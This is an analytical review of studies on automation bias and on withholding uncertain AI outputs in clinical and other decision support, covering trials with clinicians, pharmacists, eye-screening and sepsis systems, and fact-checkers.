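Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed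 to an AI or to a human expert.

Explaining the AI's predictions, one possible remedy, has helped little. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested it in 2023. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

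### Suppression in simulations

In the same year, Wang and colleagues proposed a blunter remedy, which was to hide the outputs that are more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Their AI system checked MRI scans for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury. Forty clinicians diagnosed the same 200 cases with and without the AI, two weeks apart and in random order.

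The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 diagnoses, it turned 833 wrong answers into right ones and 132 right answers into wrong ones. Those 132 made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made while using the AI, yet all the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

The AI's output ran from 0 for an intact ligament to 1 for a ruptured one. A statistical model predicted that outputs between about 0.10 and 0.88 would mislead clinicians more often than they corrected them. Of the 200 scans, 16 fell in that range. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for those 16 would prevent 41.7% of the misleading events and lose only 3.2% of the corrections.

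The gain is small, with 265 mistakes instead of 290, and the estimate may be too high because Wang and colleagues used the same data to choose the range and calculate the benefit. More importantly, no clinician used the version with suppression. For the 16 scans where the AI's advice would be withheld, Wang and colleagues substituted the answers that clinicians had given without AI. With 40 clinicians, those scans make 640 diagnoses, so the 25 mistakes avoided are about 4 in every 100. If clinicians who knew that the AI was withholding advice did about four percentage points worse on those scans than clinicians with no AI, the gain would disappear.

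Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, ran a larger simulation with emergency-department records from two hospital systems. They trained a second model, the auditor, to identify cases where the main model was likely to be wrong or uncertain, and suppressed the main model's predictions in those cases. Simulated clinicians accepted every visible warning about certain high-risk patients, such as the elderly, and 20% of the warnings about other patients. They changed a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. If no AI prediction was shown, the decision in the hospital's records stood.

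In the two tasks tested, suppression worked better than showing every prediction only when clinicians were better than the model at the task. Brown and colleagues scored decisions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In predicting which discharged patients would soon return to one of the hospitals, clinicians alone scored 0.905 and a realistic model 0.814. Showing every prediction lowered the clinicians' score to 0.814, while suppression kept it between 0.905 and 0.914. The model was better than the clinicians at spotting patients at risk of death or intensive care. On that task, clinicians scored 0.796 when shown every prediction, at most 0.784 under suppression, and 0.772 alone. This fits the comparison made earlier, in which advice is worth copying if it is more likely to be right than the person copying it.

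Because the simulated clinicians only ever became more cautious, and a missing alert did not affect them, the simulation could not have shown suppression causing more missed cases than clinicians would have had without AI. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users interpret a missing alert.

Other evaluations do not include clinicians. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a system's accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when it kept only the quarter of cases with the least uncertainty. Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images, and the system still missed 39% of the abnormal ones it kept. The remaining three-quarters, which contained most of the abnormalities, would go to experts, and the accuracy figure does not measure how well those experts would do.

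### A test with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians who know that an AI has withheld a prediction decide as they would with no AI at all. These clinicians made several decisions about each patient, whereas the wildlife volunteers made a single yes-or-no judgment about each image. The AI could therefore give the clinicians advice on some decisions about a patient and withhold it on others.

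The 45 cases came from real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathlessness. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient may have any combination of them, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to decide which of these conditions the patient had. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, so each case called for three treatment decisions.

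The 259 participants worked in hospitals in nine US states and had a median of five years in practice. Each read nine cases, with the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, they rated the likelihood of all three conditions from 0 to 100 and chose treatments. They worked through the first three cases without AI and the other six with a model that scored each condition from 0 ("unlikely") to 100 ("likely"), with 50 as the dividing line. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the system hid some scores and showed the message "the model defers to you" in their place.

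A clinician might therefore see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and the message for pneumonia. Everyone in the withholding group had to choose the correct meaning of the message before the survey let them start the AI cases. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that the clinician should make their own assessment.

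The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. The system withheld 28 of the 135 predictions (three for each of 45 patients), and about 11% of those 28 were right. It always showed the other 107, whose accuracy averaged 91%. Three of each clinician's six AI cases included at least one of the 28 predictions.

The table gives the results for those 28 predictions. A false negative for treatment means the clinician did not treat a condition that was present, and a false positive means the clinician treated one that was absent. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working with no AI.

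| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment:** accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65)* | 55% (40–69) |
| **Treatment:** false negatives | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53)* | 42% (31–53)* |
| **Treatment:** false positives | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79)* | 41% (19–68) |
| **Diagnosis:** accuracy | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67)* | 62% (47–74) |
| **Diagnosis:** false negatives | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
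| **Diagnosis:** false positives | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65)* | 21% (10–39) |

The intervals are wide and overlap heavily. The significance tests are more sensitive than the overlap suggests, because they account for differences in how hard patients are to diagnose and how well clinicians diagnose them. Even so, by a rough count, the no-AI and withholding columns are each based on fewer than 500 decisions, and the false negative rate includes only patients who had the condition.

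### More misses than with no AI, but not more than with wrong advice

Compared with having no AI, clinicians who saw the notice left about 11 more patients untreated in every 100 who needed treatment. They gave unneeded treatment about as often as without AI. A hospital that forecast its results from clinicians' unaided records would expect them to miss 31% of these conditions, but they would miss 42%.

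Clinicians missed about as many conditions when the system showed its wrong predictions (41%) as when it withheld them (42%). They gave unneeded treatment less often when it withheld them (41% instead of 55%). Wrong advice had increased both kinds of error. Withholding it removed the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed conditions, so missed conditions made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested each AI group only against the no-AI cases, so they did not test whether the five-point gain in accuracy from withholding wrong predictions instead of showing them was statistically significant.

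When a condition was present and the model was wrong about it, clinicians in the group that saw everything saw a score on the "unlikely" side. Clinicians who saw the notice instead left about as many of these patients untreated. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this illness.

The results for diagnosis are more favourable to withholding. Diagnostic accuracy was the main outcome the researchers had registered in advance, although the body of the paper concentrates on treatment. It returned to 62%, close to its original 63%. False negatives rose from 39% to 46% and false positives fell from 28% to 21%, but neither change was significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI models, cites the experiment as showing that clinicians miss more "diagnoses and treatments" after a model abstains than with no model, but the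 experiment provides firm evidence of this only for treatments.

The effect on the other 107 predictions also belongs in the balance. Clinicians' treatment decisions on those conditions were 76% accurate with no AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the withholding group. Weighting the two sets by their size gives an approximate accuracy across all 135 decisions:

- with no AI, 73%;
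- with every prediction shown, 75%;
- with the 28 predictions withheld, 77%.

On this measure, the system with withholding was the best of the three, although it increased misses on the conditions it withheld. Whether it increased total misses is less certain. On the conditions the AI scored, false negatives fell from 15% to 11%, a change too small to be significant. If both changes are real, total misses rise only when more than about 27% of the conditions patients actually had were withheld (misses fell by 4 percentage points on scored conditions and rose by 11 on withheld ones, so the threshold is 4/15).

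### Why clinicians might undertreat after a notice

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the notice as a sign that the condition was absent. They had all passed the knowledge check, but someone who answers correctly once may not apply the answer half an hour into a survey or on a busy ward. If clinicians did read the notice this way, they should also have made fewer false positive errors than they did with no AI, which was true of their diagnoses but not of their treatments.

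The other suggested explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A visible score for heart failure may make the clinician think more about heart failure and less about pneumonia. This could happen even to someone who understood the notice perfectly. An experiment that withheld all three scores for some patients would help separate the two explanations. Availability bias should fade with no other score to draw attention away, but a belief that "defers" means "absent" should still cause misses.

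Research on breast screening offers some support for the idea that people are reassured when an AI flags nothing, although the readers in that research were not notified when the AI withheld a finding. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports on a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 with cancers that the AI had missed. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined them without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI marked a region only if its suspicion score reached 10 out of 100, so cancers that scored lower were left unmarked. When the readers used the AI, their median detection rate for the cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

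That is a fall of 32 points under silence, compared with 11 points under an explicit notice in the respiratory-failure experiment. The larger fall under silence is what one would expect if a notice is better, and it agrees with the results from the medical students who checked prescriptions. But the tasks and readers were too different to compare the two numbers closely. The screening study was also small, and its researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

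The hospital results are harder to reconcile with those from the wildlife photographs, where a notice alone made people more accurate. Bondi and colleagues suspected that volunteers concentrated because they learned from the notice that the image was hard. Clinicians who saw the notice did rate the cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 with no AI and 1.20 with every prediction shown, but they still missed more. Knowing that a case is hard may be less useful to someone weighing three possible diagnoses, two of which have a number beside them, than to someone answering one question about one picture.

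### Experience with decision-support tools

Misses rose mainly among clinicians who had not used a clinical decision-support tool before. For these 181 people, the false negative rate for treatment rose from 30% with no AI to 43% when the AI withheld advice. For the 78 who had used one, it rose from 35% to 37%, and their overall accuracy returned to the 61% they had achieved without AI.

These results are weak evidence that clinicians learn to read the notice correctly with practice. The analysis was exploratory, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the differences for significance because the groups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They had been asked about "a clinical decision support tool", a label that could cover an ordinary drug alert as well as an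 AI model. The contrast is also weaker for diagnosis, where false negatives rose by five points among the experienced clinicians and by eight among the inexperienced.

Misses rose by similar amounts among physicians (11 points) and among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points), whose medical training is shorter. Wrong predictions affected the second group more. Seeing wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Withholding those predictions recovered 2 of the 10 points for physicians and 13 of the 18 for the others.

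Reactions to withholding also varied with the user in a later experiment outside medicine. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. It abstained at random, so the advice people received was equally good in both groups. Abstention made people who considered themselves knowledgeable more willing to accept the remaining advice, apparently because they had less of it to reconcile with their own views. It tended to have the opposite effect on people who thought they knew little.

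Wolczynski and colleagues measured what people do with the advice they still get, but the hospital misses occurred where advice was withheld, so their result does not explain the split among clinicians. It does mean that an average across all users can hide opposite effects, and that the people who most need guidance may react worst to losing some of it.

### How far the hospital result carries

The system in the respiratory-failure experiment withheld predictions because they were wrong, which no real system can do. A deployed system has to rely on a confidence score, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some confident mistakes. Clinicians in the experiment lost almost no good advice to withholding, so the gain in accuracy over showing everything is probably near the upper end of what they could expect in practice. The increase in misses might be more likely to recur with a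 deployed system, because clinicians saw only the message and could not know why it appeared.

The fixed order of the cases is another weakness. Everyone worked without AI first, so tiredness or impatience could have contributed to the later misses. These are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because misses fell over the same later cases for the conditions that the AI scored, though helpful predictions could have masked some fatigue. Clinicians were also answering a 20-minute online survey, with no real patient depending on them.

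No group in the experiment saw the doubtful predictions with a warning, the option Sargeant and colleagues prefer for loan applications. Brown and colleagues call for a clinical trial that compares AI advice for every patient, advice with some suppressed, and no advice, but that trial would also have no group that saw doubtful predictions with a warning.

In Wang and colleagues' knee study, clinicians saw a confidence figure and a colour code beside every AI diagnosis. They had also seen examples of AI errors, and the researchers had told them not to rely on the system completely, particularly when its confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often where it displayed a confidence of only 25%, and in that range they were less accurate with the AI than without it. This result is a reason for caution about Dratsch's suggestion, reported by RSNA, that showing the probability of each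 output could reduce automation bias.

A randomised trial with pharmacists was somewhat more encouraging, and it avoided the problem of a fixed order. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to check whether the pills in a photograph matched the prescription. Each made 100 checks with AI and 100 without, in random order. In the AI checks, all the pharmacists saw the model's advice, and half also saw a chart of its uncertainty. The advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 checks.

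| Share of correct decisions | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly approves the drug (60 checks) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly rejects the drug (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| AI rightly rejects the drug (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly approves the drug (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty protected pharmacists from advice to approve the wrong drug, but the evidence for this is weak. Only two checks were of this kind, so 15 pharmacists made 30 such decisions in each group, and the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions. The evidence for protection against wrong rejections is stronger because it rests on 240 decisions in each group, although pharmacists still did worse than with no AI. They were also faster with the uncertainty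 display in every situation except that one.

When the display showed the AI's uncertainty, pharmacists were more hesitant when the AI correctly approved a drug, and their overall accuracy was about one point lower than with plain advice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vials contain the wrong drug, the AI is right about all of them, and pharmacists behave as they did in the trial. Showing uncertainty would lead them to catch about one more wrong drug and reject about 50 more correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a rejection means a quick second look and a wrong drug could put someone in hospital, but not if pharmacists begin to treat second looks as a formality.

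## Clinics where the AI returns no result on unclear cases

The clinicians in those experiments had no patient waiting for an answer. In a clinic, someone has to decide what happens to each patient for whom the AI system gives no result. Two systems that are now several years old handled this very differently. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand rejected photographs as too poor to grade. COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model at a San Diego hospital, gave no risk score when a patient's data differed too much from its training data.

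### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, usually in another place. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and typically got an answer one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt they could tell whether disease was present but not how severe it was.

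Google's eye-screening system could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes. Beede and colleagues watched nurses use it in 11 clinics over eight months, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set a minimum image quality to protect its accuracy. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some of their pictures had blurs or dark areas that could hide important parts of the eye. This check depends on the quality of the photograph, so it differs from a confidence threshold, which depends on how sure the system is of a diagnosis. A clinician who knows a clinic's lighting may still be able to read a picture that fails the check.

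Nurses sometimes retook or edited photographs the AI had rejected. They found rejections especially frustrating when they believed the eye was healthy. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, so every new attempt held up the queue. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they might have to spend time and money on an immediate referral.

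At first, when the AI rejected an image, the patient was automatically referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, points out that follow-up appointments further from home meant more time off work. Under the old arrangement, the same blurred photograph would have gone to a specialist by email, and the patient would have travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. Much of the extra travel and time off work therefore came from the rule that sent patients to another clinic before a specialist had seen the photograph, rather than from the rejection itself.

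During the study, Google's researchers changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The change gave work back to the specialists whose scarcity was the reason for using AI, but they had to read only a fifth of the images.

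A trial that ran at nine Thai sites from December 2018 to March 2020 suggests that patients who get no result miss a valuable check for eye disease. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) found that the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked every image caught 84.8%. The two raised false alarms about equally often. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral, but that figure combines people referred for signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

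### How often newer eye-screening systems give no result

Rejection rates still vary widely. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, reports that 3% to 24% of images were rejected and that the patients concerned either got no conclusion or needed a referral. In another study it covers, the AI called 36% of images ungradable and an ophthalmologist called 16% ungradable, so the ophthalmologist found at least 20 of every 36 images the AI rejected good enough to grade.

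Some patients get no result because their set of images is incomplete. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, missing images prevented one system, IDx-DR, from analysing 7.8% of patients and another, RetCAD, from analysing 5.7%. IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, which is a problem for someone with only one eye, while RetCAD can work from a single image.

A system can also reject too few images. In an Indian clinic described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the AI graded 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 ungradable, including the four the AI rejected. Of those 50, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens and block the view of the retina, and the AI graded all 21. A patient with a cataract could therefore get a retinopathy grade without learning that the photograph was unreadable or why. According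 to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, screening programmes usually refer patients with ungradable images because about half of them have significant eye disease. A system that grades every image therefore loses a warning sign of disease.

Many patients do not attend the appointments they are referred to. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients followed up a referral when they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for a human grader. Suppose a clinic gets no result for 200 of the 1,000 people it screens and refers all 200 elsewhere. If half attend, 100 go unexamined, and if half of those have eye disease, the clinic has missed 50 people who needed care. The real number could be higher or lower, because the Rwandan patients had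 been told they showed signs of disease, and people told only that a photograph failed may respond differently.

A poor photograph is easier to fix while the patient is still there. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which involved human graders and no AI, 31.0% of patients had at least one eye that a grader could not assess. After drops to widen the pupils, the figure was 11.4%. The software described in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* has no "ungradable" category and instead warns the operator that an image is poor and prompts the operator to take another.

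Published accuracy figures often leave out patients whose images can't be graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results, and a pooled estimate that AI systems catch 95.3% of patients who need a referral. If that estimate covers only gradable images, and a fifth of the patients who need a referral get no result, the system catches about 76% of them on the day. The US Food and Drug Administration treats false positives and false negatives as key factors when it weighs a medical device's benefits and risks, but a "no result" is neither, so an assessment has to count it separately.

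The consequences also depend on whether the programme already has people reading images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 English screening episodes in which human graders assessed every image set that the software marked as diseased, plus a random 10% of the rest. A programme like that has staff who can read the images the software rejects. IDx-DR works without a physician's review at the point of care, and its maker reports that over 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Such a clinic can only retake a rejected image or send the patient elsewhere, unless it arranges for someone to read the images the software rejects.

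### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Hospitals use software to watch for it, but frequent false alarms lead staff to stop responding to alerts, a problem called alarm fatigue. At Duke University's hospital, workers had learned to dismiss an older system's sepsis pop-ups, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

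Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know*, designed COMPOSER to raise fewer false alarms by giving no score when a patient's data are unfamiliar. Every hour, it goes through these steps:

1. It takes the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details, and gives older measurements less weight. At the setting where training begins, a day-old measurement counts for 54% as much as a fresh one. Training then adjusts the rate for each measurement.
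2. A neural network compresses all this into a shorter list of numbers, H.
3. The model compares H with two reference sets of M training examples each, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. It measures the similarity of two examples by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. An example's strangeness is the negative of its total similarity to the others: ηᵢ = −Σ cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ), summed over every j except i.
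4. For each reference set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as strange as the new one: p = (number of examples with ηᵢ ≥ η_new) / M.
5. If p is 5% or less for both sets, the model labels the case "indeterminate". If p is above 5% for either set, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis.

Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples (3%) and 20 of the others (2%) are at least as strange as the new patient, the model gives no score. If 200 of the others (20%) were at least as strange, the patient would get a score.

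This method, called conformal prediction, withholds different cases than a confidence threshold would. It gives a score to a familiar-looking patient with a 50% risk but none to an unfamiliar-looking one, even if the second network would have put that patient's risk at 95%. It can therefore stop some confident mistakes that a threshold lets through. It would not stop mistakes that come from a shortcut learned in training, such as looking for a chest tube, because those patients look familiar.

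### How many alarms it removes

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the sepsis model COMPOSER on records from two US hospital systems. In intensive care, it labelled 25% to 28% of hours without sepsis and 12% to 14% of hours with sepsis indeterminate. In emergency departments, it did so for 14% to 16% of hours without sepsis and 7% to 10% of hours with sepsis. Because the model runs again every hour, few patients never got a score, and typically only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour labelled indeterminate.

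On patients from a hospital system that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency department, the rate was 0.038 instead of 0.172. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute these reductions of 85% and 78% to the indeterminate label.

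Comparing COMPOSER with the simpler network cannot show that withholding unclear results reduced false alarms, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's other features, such as the reduced weight for old measurements. In intensive care, the simpler network's score was wrongly above its alarm threshold in 33.0% of the hours without sepsis, compared with 9.3% for COMPOSER. If indeterminate hours count as hours without an alarm, withholding could explain the whole difference only if at least 85% of those hours would otherwise have been false alarms. A fair test would run COMPOSER with and without the indeterminate label.

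How much COMPOSER reduces false alarms also depends on the model it is compared with. In intensive care, a commercial sepsis model in use at the first hospital raised 0.132 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.029 for COMPOSER. In the emergency department, the rates were almost the same, at 0.050 for the commercial model and 0.047 for COMPOSER. But COMPOSER warned earlier there, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for the commercial model.

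### What happened to patients in San Diego

UC San Diego introduced COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, in two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert appeared with the main reasons for the score. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis before that date with 1,152 who had it in the following five months. They also used the earlier trend, the season, patient numbers and how ill patients were to predict what would have happened without COMPOSER.

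| | Before | Predicted without COMPOSER (95% interval) | With COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0) | 9.5% |
| Recommended set of treatments and tests completed | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics given on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4) | 84.6% |

The gap between predicted and actual mortality was 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths among the 1,152 patients. Actual mortality fell by 0.8 points between the periods before and after, or about nine deaths. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the prediction that mortality was about to rise. That prediction is reasonable, since sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter, but it cannot be checked. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, although both used the same model.

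Nurses received about 235 alerts a month in total, or 1.65 each. They closed only 5.9% without choosing a response, and this did not change much over the five months, so there was little sign of alarm fatigue. In about 55% of cases, they said they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients tended to get antibiotics sooner. Boussina and colleagues suggest this may explain the lower mortality. But the nurses may have escalated the patients who were most obviously ill and would have been treated quickly anyway.

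*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that the evidence linking sepsis alerts to lower mortality comes from non-randomised studies. The San Diego hospitals had also surveyed and trained their nurses before the launch and gave them frequent feedback afterwards. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the alert may simply have made staff more aware of sepsis. The study had no group of similar patients treated at the same time without COMPOSER, so it cannot separate these effects from those of the model's predictions.

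The study by Boussina and colleagues is even weaker evidence that withholding scores helped. Every patient in the second period had the version that withheld them, so there is nothing to compare it with. The study also followed only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so it missed any direct benefit of fewer false alarms to patients without sepsis, who might avoid unnecessary antibiotics.

### Who takes the case next

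When COMPOSER withheld an alert in San Diego, patients got the same care they would have had without the model, provided that staff kept looking for sepsis as before. Nobody had to travel, and the model ran again an hour later. When the AI in Thailand rejected a photograph, the patient didn't get the answer they had come for, and someone else had to provide it. A designer can therefore withhold doubtful alarms fairly freely, but needs a person ready to take the case before withholding a screening result.

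The condition about staff matters because the alert appeared only for high scores. The system gave no alert for either indeterminate or low-risk patients, which comes close to silent withholding. The medical students who checked prescriptions missed far more errors when a system was running but silent than when they knew they had no system. If emergency department nurses began to treat the lack of an alert as reassurance, withholding would weaken the checks that make it safe. Boussina and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

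Shashikumar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggested sorting indeterminate cases by cause and attaching a recommendation to each, such as ordering more laboratory tests when too many results are missing. Staff would then know what the model needs to give a result, as they do when prompted to retake a photograph.

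*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later UC San Diego system that passes some doubtful cases to a second AI model. When COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain range, where its alarms are seldom right, a language model assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and influenza. COMPOSER still gives no score for patients whose data it flags as unfamiliar.

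## Fact-checkers and loan officers shown full, coarse or no AI probabilities

Neither the Thai clinics nor the San Diego hospitals ran the same AI system with and without its uncertain outputs. Two groups of economists came closer to that comparison in online experiments, one with members of the public checking facts and the other with loan specialists. The economists disagree about whether a coarse signal can work better than an exact probability. The most likely reason is that the fact-checkers could find information the AI didn't have, while the loan specialists could not.

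### One curve that settles what to show

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, base the choice of what to show people on a single curve, V(x). Here x is an AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x and then looks into the statement makes the right decision. V(x) therefore reflects factors such as how much the person knows, how far they trust the AI and whether they stop trying when x is close to 0 or 1.

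Whether the AI or a person should decide depends on the height of the curve. An AI that labels a statement true whenever x is above 50%, and false otherwise, is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Suppose hypothetically that V(0.8) is 0.75. Bringing in a person then lowers accuracy by five percentage points, because the AI alone would be right 80% of the time. If V(0.5) is 0.60, a person raises accuracy by ten points, because the AI alone would be right half the time.

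How the curve bends determines how much to tell the decision-maker. If half of the statements score 0.4 and half score 0.6, a designer could show each exact score or show 0.5 for all of them. Showing 0.5 would be honest, since half of the statements are true.

| Invented values | V(0.4) | V(0.6) | Average with exact scores | V(0.5), with scores pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use the extra detail | 66% | 68% | 67% | 62% |
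| People relax as soon as the AI leans either way | 62% | 62% | 62% | 66% |

With the first set of values, pooling loses five points. The curve is convex (a straight line joining any two of its points lies on or above it), and pooling can never help when the curve is convex. With the second set, people work hardest when the AI is no use to them, the curve bulges upwards in the middle, and pooling gains four points. Where the curve is straight, pooling makes no difference.

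For an ideal reasoner whose evidence is independent of the AI's, the curve is always convex and never drops below max(x, 1 − x), which restates Blackwell's result. For anyone else, researchers have to measure the curve. The method lets them forecast how people would do under any other display from only one experiment, in which people see every probability.

The forecasts assume that a person who sees "50%" does equally well whether all such statements really scored 50%, or half scored 10% and half scored 90%. This might be false, because people will do better on the mixture if the statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested their forecasts in a second experiment.

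### Five policies for checking facts

The participants, recruited through Prolific, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, as about 65% of them were. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no web access, and the researchers had recalibrated its probabilities. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance of a $20 prize.

In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. But when the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right on 62% of statements, well above chance. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. The curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability looked convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

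In September, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. Under two of the policies, the AI settled the statements it was confident about and people judged only the rest. The table gives accuracy over all statements, including those the AI settled.

| Who decides | What people see | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
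| AI when confident, people otherwise | 57% every time | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | 65% every time | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The top two results are the most direct test so far of whether to show people a system's least certain outputs. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest, showing them its exact probabilities raised overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Based on that p-value, I estimate that the true effect is probably between a loss of 0.3 points and a gain of 0.7. People judged a little under half of the statements, so even a 0.7-point overall gain would mean a gain of only about 1.5 points on the statements they judged.

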